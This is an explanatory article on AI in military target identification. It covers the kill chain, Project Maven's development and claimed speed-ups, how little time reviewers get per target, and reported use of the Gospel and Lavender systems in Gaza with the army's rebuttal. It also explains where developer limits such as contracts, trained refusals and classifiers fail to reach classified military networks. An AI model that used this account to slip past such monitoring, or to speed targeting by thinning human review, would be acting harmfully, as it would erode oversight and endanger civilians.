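# AI in military target identification: faster targeting and the limits AI developers set

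## How the kill chain works and where AI enters it

Target identification is the military task of determining what a detected object is, or who a detected person is, and whether they may be a lawful target. Analysts long did this by hand, searching photographs, reading intercepted messages and arguing over what they had found. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of the searching and reading, and increasingly for ranking the results. Some of the software comes from defence contractors such as Palantir, and some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose general-purpose models the public also uses. Developers of such models have tried to prohibit a few military uses, chiefly weapons that fire without human control. These developments raise questions about how much human judgement remains when targets arrive faster than before, who decides what the prohibitions mean, and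 whether anyone can enforce them against an army.

Both questions depend on where the software sits in what militaries call the kill chain, the steps from noticing a possible target to striking it and checking the result. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the American list of steps to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force Chief of Staff, who predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later. The November 2021 edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives the fullest public account of what staff do at each step. The Air Force issued a revision on 1 May 2026 which, according to its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), adds requirements on reducing civilian harm.

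### One launcher, six steps

Suppose a satellite image of a wooded valley shows a long vehicle under netting, two hundred metres from a village school. Staff suspect it is a mobile missile launcher.

To find a vehicle such as a launcher by hand, analysts examine images of the places listed in a collection plan and compare each with older images of the same ground. They cannot look at everything. Retired Army General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that his forces often left information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. A vision model can scan every image, but it produces only candidates, each marked by a box around the vehicle with a label and a score, such as "launcher, 0.87".

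Fixing the candidate means confirming what it is and locating it precisely enough to aim at. Staff turn a drone or a radar satellite towards the valley, look for other reports from the area and estimate how long the vehicle will stay. Much of target identification happens at this step, which is the best chance to discover that the supposed launcher is a timber lorry or a decoy. Software can match the image with radio intercepts and earlier sightings, and a language model can draft a summary of the reports. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes a Pentagon manual on the "negative strategic repercussions" that careless target development can bring.

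An operator then has to follow the launcher on video, switching from one sensor to the next. If cloud or trees hide it, staff may have to fix its position again, or even find it again. Tracking software follows the launcher from frame to frame and raises an alert when it moves. Analysts can also play recorded footage backwards to learn which depot it came from.

The fourth step is called "target". Staff choose the effect they want and the weapon to produce it, and estimate the damage to the school and its surroundings. They check the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, and then ask for approval. According to Air Force doctrine, this can be the lengthiest step because staff must satisfy so many requirements. Software can do the calculations and much of the paperwork, but a person still gives the approval. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support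 systems* notes that these systems may propose targets, calculate the expected collateral damage or suggest a course of action.

To engage a target, staff confirm that it is hostile and send an order to the operator of the chosen weapon, who must receive and understand it. Guidance software may steer the munition over the last few hundred metres. An autonomous weapon would also pick out the vehicle on its own.

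Assessment begins when the first evidence comes back. Analysts compare images from before and after the strike, and change-detection software shortens this comparison. They typically need an hour or two with the first images to give an initial estimate of the damage. A judgement about the enemy's whole missile force takes weeks or months. If the launcher survived, staff may recommend another strike, and the launcher goes back into the kill chain.

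In practice the steps overlap. An armed drone that spots the launcher may find and fix it almost at once, and its crew may then strike without a lengthy approval process. When staff work through the steps in sequence, software speeds up some more than others. It saves the most labour at find and fix, where the work is looking and reading, and the least at approval, where someone has to weigh a decision and take responsibility for it. Candidate targets therefore accumulate at the approval stage.

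### Three things that go by the name "AI"

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to debate military AI as if it were one technology, because a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another.

Computer vision detects and labels objects in images. A vision model learns from example pictures and is liable to fail when a scene differs from them, for instance because of fresh paint, snow or a good decoy. Wood and colleagues calculate that the more than 800,000 frames reportedly used to train the algorithm in the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, would make less than ten hours of film at cinema speed. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the data, since varied stills teach a model more than consecutive frames do, but a large number of training images is by itself weak evidence of reliability.

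A language model produces text. It can read and translate reports, answer questions about them, and rank options and give reasons for the ranking. Anthropic's Claude is a language model, though it and its rivals now also accept images. The typical error of a language model is a false statement in persuasive prose. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) argues that this persuasiveness makes commanders and analysts more likely to accept the mistake. Maven, the US military's main AI-assisted targeting platform, contains both vision models and language models, which is one reason arguments about "the AI" in it easily become confused.

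An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. It need not contain AI. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that landmines are sometimes counted as autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that hunted radar transmitters and arguably met the Pentagon's current definition.

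### Why a recommendation is not a weapon

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides. It may use vision, language models or plain statistical scoring. If such a system recommends the launcher as a target, the strike doesn't happen until an officer clicks to approve it, whereas an autonomous weapon already released over the valley would strike without further action by its crew.

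According to Blanchard and Bruun, a false identification by an autonomous weapon leads directly to an attack, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, also distinguishes systems by who selects the target.

A high acceptance rate does not move a system across that line. An approval rate of 99 in 100 could mean that officers checked every recommendation and found the software good, or that they stopped checking. In either case, a person could have said no, and superiors or a court can ask why that person did not.

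Blanchard and Bruun warn that haste and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, can turn decision-support software into a "de facto" autonomous weapon, with the operator as a passive approver. Because the problem is how people use the software, the remedy is to give reviewers time and the authority to refuse, which reclassifying the software would not do. Some equipment does change category when it switches modes. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does.

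The wording of developers' prohibitions matters because a ban on weapons that fire without human approval does not cover a system in which a person hurriedly approves every recommendation.

### What the law needs to know

The law of armed conflict places three duties on those who plan and decide on attacks. Blanchard and Bruun trace these duties to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and to customary law, which also binds states that haven't joined the treaty, including the United States. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the duties apply to any use of force, with or without AI.

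Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. It requires information about what a thing is and what it is doing now. The Air Force manual separates a target's physical characteristics, which sensors can detect, from its functional ones, which are often hard to discern because nobody can observe them directly. A launcher's shape is strong evidence that it is a military objective. A house that the enemy has turned into a command post still looks like a house, so even a vision model that recognises houses perfectly will not help identify it as a target. People are even harder to assess because civilians can lose their protection through their conduct, by taking a direct part in hostilities.

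Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. To judge a strike on the launcher, staff need to know who will be in the school at the time, what the chosen warhead would do to the building, and how much destroying the launcher would help the campaign. Software can help estimate the casualties and blast damage. A commander has to weigh dead pupils against a destroyed launcher and answer for the decision, because the two have no common unit.

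Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. They may wait until a nearby school empties, choose a smaller munition, warn people where circumstances permit, or call off the strike if the facts change. To make these decisions, they need to know how old each piece of evidence is, where it came from, and what alternatives are available. A confidence score, such as 0.87, doesn't provide this information. Verification also takes time, and faster targeting tends to leave less of it.

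### The arithmetic of review

A simple average shows how much time people have to carry out these checks:

*average review time per target = reviewers × hours worked ÷ number of targets*

If ten reviewers each work eight hours and share 40 targets, they have an average of two hours per target. If software then finds and fixes 400 candidates in the same day, and all of them go forward, the average falls to 12 minutes. To get back to two hours, the headquarters would need 100 reviewers or a cap of 40 targets a day. Doubling the staff to 20 would raise the average only to 24 minutes. The average must fall if the list grows faster than the staff, but faster identification need not shorten review if commanders keep the number of targets the same. They could even move the analysts whom the software has freed into reviewing.

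The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that reviewers do nothing else all day. It also gives the total reviewer time per target, which two reviewers would have to share. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, proposed that a second authority should approve AI-recommended strikes above a set threshold of risk. If two officers had to review each of the 400 targets separately, each officer would have six minutes per target. The same article describes a hypothetical case with far less time, in which a commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise.

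Defenders of the software can fairly reply that a reviewer with a well-organised file may learn more in 12 minutes than a predecessor did in two hours of searching through folders. Blanchard and Bruun accept that such tools can free people for higher-order thinking. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test on simulated social-media posts that illustrates the time saved. A typical file ran to about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours to read. The model Claude Mythos Preview produced its full assessment in about 11 minutes.

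At that reading speed, a human reviewer can read about 3,000 words in 12 minutes, or a twelfth of the file. The reviewer has to rely on the machine's summary for the rest, and a summary cannot serve as an independent check on itself. The first question in The Cove's proposed script for legal officers is whether evidence they hold apart from the AI shows that the target is lawful.

### Where a developer can place a limit

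A company that supplies a model for this work can try to restrict its use through contract terms, the model's training, or monitoring of what customers do.

The contract usually includes the developer's usage policy, its written rules on what customers may do. According to the Brennan Center, Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise that it would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. CBS News reported that OpenAI published language from its own Pentagon agreement, which OpenAI said honoured its "red lines". A written term can address purposes that no software could detect, and a court can read it. But somebody must interpret the words, and the developer must first learn of a breach. In the launcher example, the officer's click would probably keep the strike outside a ban on fully autonomous weapons, however little thought the officer gave it.

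Developers train models to decline certain requests, and these refusals don't require anyone at the company to monitor use. But a refusal can be based only on the information the model receives. A request to summarise six reports about a lorry in a valley may come from a journalist, an aid agency or a targeting cell, and the text may not show which.

AI suppliers can monitor use as it happens. A classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers, can flag or block them, and staff can look for patterns across requests that seem harmless individually. Anthropic says it has added classifiers to block surveillance and conventional-weapons misuse on its own platform. On a classified military network, however, the supplier sees only the traffic the customer allows, and a classifier's alerts may not reach anyone outside the armed forces.

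## How Maven sped up American targeting

Maven began in April 2017 as a Pentagon project to label objects in drone video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, now oversees it. In a *Written Statement for the Record* for a House subcommittee, Stanley (2026) recalls that when the project began, analysts often spent sixteen-hour days watching the feeds for small anomalies. Maven's first chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, wanted software to scan the video and alert an analyst when something appeared.

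### From drone video to artillery

Much of what the public knows about the early years comes from interviews by the journalist Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts how the team got its first algorithms to Somalia by the end of 2017, where special operators found them useless and disconnected them. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and that it marked far more than the operators wanted to see. Someone who understood drone analysis then joined the operators and helped them adjust the display, which included deciding whether to mark a person with a box or with a blob that might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During one live raid, an algorithm detected somebody hiding in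 the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

Google, an early partner, withdrew after its employees protested in 2018, and Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan. Palantir built a map display that combined the data and the detections. This became the Maven Smart System, which is what most people now mean by "Maven".

In 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, began testing the system for targeting. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an evening test that summer at a base in North Carolina. Software scanned satellite images and proposed a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a HIMARS rocket launcher. The corps later held a series of such exercises, called Scarlet Dragon. Satellite images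 were a useful addition because an enemy can shoot down or jam a drone more easily than a satellite.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used Maven to find Russian targets and passed their locations to the Ukrainians. American officers called these "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States had entered the war. According to Kraus, they shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Manson told Hendrix that the software still wasn't good enough, but that its supporters in the Pentagon could now cite a real war as evidence that it helped.

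### Who builds it and who uses it

Palantir is the main software integrator, but many other companies have supplied parts. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Probasco (2024) counted at least 21 software and AI firms, and interviewees suggested there might have been as many as 70. The defence contractor ECS Federal recruited and replaced these firms, which ranged from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the satellite company Maxar to small AI firms such as Clarifai and CrowdAI. Managers sometimes assigned several vendors to the same task. ECS says it has delivered more than 1,500 models to the government. A figure for "Maven's accuracy" therefore describes whichever model a unit was running at the time.

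Every American combatant command uses Maven (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026), and NATO bought its own version in 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps made Maven available to all of its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Many users have no role in choosing targets. *Cameron Stanley: Pentagon Finding More Uses for Maven* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among the system's functions.

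The Pentagon also raised the ceiling on its Maven contract above $1 billion in 2025. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, a formal acquisition programme with its own budget line. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform for fiscal year 2027, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an overview by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

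### From a yellow box to a strike

CSIS also gives the clearest public account of what a user sees. Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto one map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst then accepts or rejects each label.

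Once a user selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft or launchers that could strike it, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The request then goes up the chain of command for approval, and the order goes out through the same system. After the strike, analysts use the video and satellite feeds to assess the damage, and they can store their assessments in Maven. Stanley said in a presentation in March 2026 that staff used to do this in "about eight or nine systems", moving detections between them by hand. A good part of the speed-up therefore comes from putting data in one place and sending messages digitally. This is ordinary software engineering, and it would still save time if analysts made every detection themselves, without AI.

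The confirmation step can be very quick. One officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who led the corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and expected that "all this stuff will become automated". Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) said Maven would begin sending commanders some "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. Commanders could still refuse to strike based on such a report, but no analyst would have reviewed it before they received it.

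Maven gained language models after vision models. In 2023 Palantir showed an imagined version in which an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield and received suggested courses of action. In November 2024 it announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and Claude became the language model inside Maven, though Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has put that role in doubt. The new tools let users ask questions about uploaded documents, set up assistants with access to a unit's own data, and build small functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and look for patterns over time. For example, a vision model can mark a lorry in forty images, and a language model can suggest that the lorry is supplying a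 missile unit. That suggestion is more useful to a targeting officer than forty marked images, but harder to check at a glance.

### How much faster, and who measured it

The best-known figure comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war that began in 2003. Many people regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in American military history. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise. But Probasco does not define "performance" or give a number of targets, a time per target or an error rate for either cell. The smaller cell also fired at practice targets rather than working in a real war, and it benefited from two decades of improvements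 in sensors and networks. The comparison is good evidence that Maven saves a great deal of labour, but the hundred-to-one ratio is only a rough guide to how much.

The Army has said it wants units in exercises to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If a cell of 20 people made them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

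The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says that passing targeting data took 12 hours in 2020 and now takes under a minute. Replacing a manual process with a digital message could plausibly explain the drop. These figures don't include the time spent deciding whether the target is lawful.

Almost all the figures for combat come from officials. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" during the 2026 campaign against Iran, and had cut the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. Central Command made a more modest claim, which Manson relayed to Hendrix, that AI helps speed up processes that once took hours or days, sometimes to as little as seconds. A search through stored images might well speed up that much, but people could not estimate civilian harm and check the law if the whole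 sequence from finding a target to approving a strike took seconds. Stanley did not say which steps the figure covered or how they were timed.

The claims about language models have a similar weakness. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that these models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026), also citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. The two claims agree, but both came through Manson and may well share a source. Processing a target is also different from striking it. American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign, or about 340 a day, so the higher capacity would be nearly fifteen times the number they struck. The Ukrainian record of 267 in a day is firmer because it specifically counts locations the corps passed on, although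 it doesn't show how many were correct.

### Accuracy, and what a detection leaves out

Early reports of Maven's accuracy differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that, a week into combat trials in the Middle East, the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy. Kraus, citing Manson, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Conditions differed, and the two figures may also measure different things. Suppose 100 vehicles cross the screen, and a model marks 80 of them along with 120 rocks and shadows. It has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 60 per cent of its detections are wrong.

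Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time and only 30 per cent in snow, according to the Kyiv Independent's summary, *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. The likely reason for the drop in snow is that the training data emphasised deserts, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. CSIS considers that Maven has improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises, so the 60 per cent figure is probably out of date, but CSIS gives no newer error rate. A 2026 paper from West Point's Modern War Institute still claims only that algorithms can beat people at finding objects on a large scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy".

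Probasco describes how soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it, and how operators switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. Defenders of Maven have this kind of human judgement in mind, and it evidently worked. But it depends on users seeing that the output is wrong, which is easier on a range, where somebody knows what the targets are, than in a war, where users may not find out what they hit until after the strike.

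Even a correct detection may not identify a lawful target. In October 2019 American forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human analysts had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in the judgement about who was inside, which no vision model had made.

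Shabibi also looked for an overall effect in Somalia, one of the first places where the military used Maven. Civilian harm rose after Maven arrived, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software reduced it. This is the closest thing to an outside measurement of Maven's results, and it counts against the claim that AI makes strikes safer, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, and according to Manson, the operators in Somalia disconnected the first algorithms, so the software may have had little part in the early strikes.

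### Why commanders want speed

Militaries want faster targeting first because some targets move. A missile launcher may be gone within the hour, and even a perfect record of its old position would then be useless. If the launcher is preparing to fire, delay can also mean deaths among the troops or townspeople it is aiming at. V Corps, an Army headquarters in Europe, makes a similar argument in DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an account of a 2026 exercise. It says commanders who quickly understand a complex battlefield can seize the initiative, while others are left reacting to threats.

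Speed can protect a unit's own soldiers in less obvious ways. The person in the bushes in Somalia, for example, might have shot someone on the raid. One Maven team member, who had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". Another blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten civilians in an American drone strike in Kabul, which Maven had not assisted, arguing that better software would have recognised them. These last two arguments are about accuracy, not speed, and they hold only where the software detects something that people miss. A faster system could still help in such cases if it gave the crew another minute to look.

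Another reason to use AI is the shortage of people. Maxar's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's satellite images. Cukor estimated that before such tools, staff spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and the rest assembling it. A headquarters of 20 people is also easier to move and hide than one of 2,000, and it puts fewer people within range of enemy missiles. In Donahue's view, American forces have to fight at this speed if an adversary does.

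These arguments leave open how a headquarters should use the time it saves. In the earlier example, ten reviewers had two hours for each of 40 targets a day. Suppose they spend 90 minutes of that gathering the facts and 30 minutes checking them. If software cuts the gathering to 10 minutes, they could keep to 40 targets and check each one for 110 minutes, keep the 30-minute check and handle 120 targets, or cut the check to 10 minutes and handle 240. All three count as faster targeting, but only the first gives civilians near a target more protection than before.

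Critics think commanders will choose more targets. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that large target volumes threaten careful review even where a person formally decides. McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026), in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, conclude that AI can generate potential targets faster than people can accurately validate them. Manson has said that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. The Pentagon's praise for Maven supports the critics, since officials cite the number of targets struck and the hours saved, but seldom the number of bad targets that reviewers caught. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but that depends on how many targets commanders choose to pursue.

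### The civilian environment layer and the 97 per cent

The Pentagon has also used Maven to give targeting staff better information about civilians. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes a "civilian environment layer", which adds data about civilians and their surroundings to the map that commanders already use. The center built it to support targeting, intelligence and planning. A targeting officer who sees a clinic on the same screen as a launcher is less likely to overlook it than one who has to ask another office.

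The report describes a 97 per cent cut in the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment. That figure comes from a separate pilot, although it is often linked to this layer. The center had loaded its guidance on civilian harm into AskSage, an AI platform that the Army uses, and worked with a company to connect the resulting assistant to Maven. Civil-affairs staff of the 18th Airborne Corps tried the assistant during the 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise.

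A 97 per cent cut would reduce a five-hour task to nine minutes. The report does not give the original time, the number of records, the error rate, or what staff had to do before a record counted as validated. The time saved does not show that staff checked the records properly, since approving every entry unread would also have been much faster. To measure accuracy, the center could have planted known errors in the data, such as a school marked as closed that had reopened, and compared how many staff caught with and without the assistant. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the 97 per cent figure, and that a result from one exercise may not carry over to other places.

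According to the report, the pilot conserved "critical staff bandwidth for other tasks", so staff did not use the time saved to examine the same information for longer. The center shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) cites officials who said it was no larger in July 2026. With so few staff, an assistant that does most of the work may be better than no check at all. If it proves reliable, it will also raise the legal standard, on Shoker and Dorsey's reading, because an attacker who skips a further precaution that technology has made feasible has a harder time claiming to have done everything the law requires.

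## Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza and Microsoft's withdrawal of service

Officials have made many public claims about Maven's speed, but there is little public testimony about how people check its results. Intelligence officers have described in detail how people checked the results of the software that the Israeli army used in Gaza, though the army disputes much of what they said. Most of this testimony comes from current and former officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call.

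### The Gospel and the supply of buildings

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings to strike. The army openly acknowledges the system. On 2 November 2023, less than a month after Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel, its spokesperson said that the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* also quotes an interview in which Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021.

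Officers told the magazine that the Gospel processes more data than tens of thousands of analysts could, and that its recommendations include the private homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Each file on a home includes an estimate of how many civilians an attack would probably kill, and commanders set a limit on that number. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", for example, officers may attack any target with five or fewer expected civilian deaths.

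In the first 35 days of the war the army attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with roughly 136 a day during the 11 days of fighting in 2021. Officers from earlier operations said that the air force had run out of worthwhile targets after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. This shortage had limited the bombing, and the Gospel seems to have eased it, though by how much is uncertain because nobody has published the share of the 15,000 targets that came from the system. The software does not explain which kinds of building the army chose. Of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days, the army classed 1,329 as "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. Officers with experience of such strikes said the main purpose was to put pressure on civilians, which is a policy decision.

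A person still looked at each building before an attack, but one former intelligence officer said this did not have to take long. Another, who worked in the army's targeting division, said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Staff judged this way have little reason to reject a target.

### How a score became a name on a list

Lavender rates how likely a person is to be a militant. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on accounts from six intelligence officers who worked with AI targeting in the war, describes the method. Engineers gave the software data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It learned which features those people shared, then searched for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.

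Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, until 2024, gave examples of such features in a 2021 book about a similar machine. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Militants may do these things to avoid detection, but people displaced by war do them too.

Commanders chose the threshold score that put a person on the list. For example, a man who scored 72 would be a potential target if the threshold were 70, but not if it were 80. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that on days when the army was short of targets, it "attacked at a lower threshold", and superiors shouted for more. B. added that when commanders defined a Hamas operative broadly, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

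Some of these errors probably began in the training data. A source who had worked with the data science team said the data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on rescue workers' phone calls as examples of militants' calls will give other rescue workers high scores.

The army wanted such a long list because its policy had changed. Before the war, officers said, it reserved the term "human target" for senior operatives, and staff gathered evidence of each one's role, address and movements. After 7 October it extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. Staff could not assemble tens of thousands of files by hand.

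Officers then entered names into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a listed person entered the family home. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 names, without asking anyone, because the number of attacks had fallen. Two officers said that the army also set in advance how many civilians it could kill in a strike on a junior militant, at 15 by one account and 20 by the other, which would mean that nobody judged the proportionality of individual strikes.

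### The twenty-second check

According to the magazine's sources, the army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army authorised general use on that basis. From then on, the officers said, they had to treat Lavender's output much like an order, without looking at the raw intelligence. For a suspected junior militant, their one check was to listen for a male voice, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

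B. described spending "20 seconds for each target" and having "zero added value as a human". At that rate, checking 37,000 names, the largest number the magazine reports, would take about 206 hours. Ten officers working eight-hour days would finish in under three days. Giving each name two hours, as ten reviewers did for each of 40 targets in the earlier example, would take them 925 working days, too long for any headquarters to keep that standard of review.

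But B. also mentioned doing only "dozens" of checks a day. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, and an eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes for each. Other duties may have filled the rest of B.'s day, but the figures suggest that the check was short mainly because the protocol required so little. Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation, as these officers also describe being instructed to accept the system's output.

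More time would not have helped officers much if they had still checked only for a male voice. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when an operative gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, who would also pass that check. To catch the error, an officer would have needed separate evidence of who was carrying the phone.

Not every officer regretted this. One argued that a junior militant did not justify the time. Despite the criticism, B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". B.'s comparison is a serious argument for using software to assess evidence consistently, but it doesn't show that a voice check was enough.

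### What the error rate would mean

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who did not belong on it. The 10 per cent figure comes from a sample, so the true rate could be higher or lower. If, for example, 30 of 300 sampled names were wrong, sampling error would allow a true rate of about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people.

The larger doubts concern what the staff measured. They checked affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and ministries, and working in a ministry does not make a person a lawful target. The sample also reflected the threshold in use when it was drawn. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so the error rate was probably above 10 per cent when the list was longest. The magazine's other figures also suggest a higher error rate. Israel estimated that Hamas had about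 30,000 members in Gaza, yet a list of 37,000 that was 90 per cent right would contain 33,300 militants. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, as could a loose definition of "operative".

None of these numbers is a count of deaths. The officers disagree about how much of the list the army acted on. One, E., said the army bombed junior militants on a mass scale for only a week or two, then stopped mainly to save munitions. Another said that a few weeks into the war, the tracking programs had grown to include everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, the army attacked far fewer people than were on the list.

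The sourcing is also uneven. Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000, which B. called the number "at its peak", and the total rose and fell with the threshold. A later legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute made the claim firmer, citing "at least 37,000" recommendations within six weeks. Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds. Several officers described the sample and its 90 per cent result, but nobody outside the army has seen the data. The Guardian's own report on Lavender does not independently confirm the magazine's account, because it used the same six officers' testimony, as an extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website shows.

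### What the army says

The Israeli military rejected the account in a long statement, which the Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The army says Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It says that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm to civilians from each strike. It also denies any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. UPI (2024) reported that an army spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended Lavender a few days after the story appeared.

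The army's denial that its systems make predictions is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, a colonel. He described a machine that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also insisted that people "of flesh and blood" take the decisions, which supports another part of the army's position.

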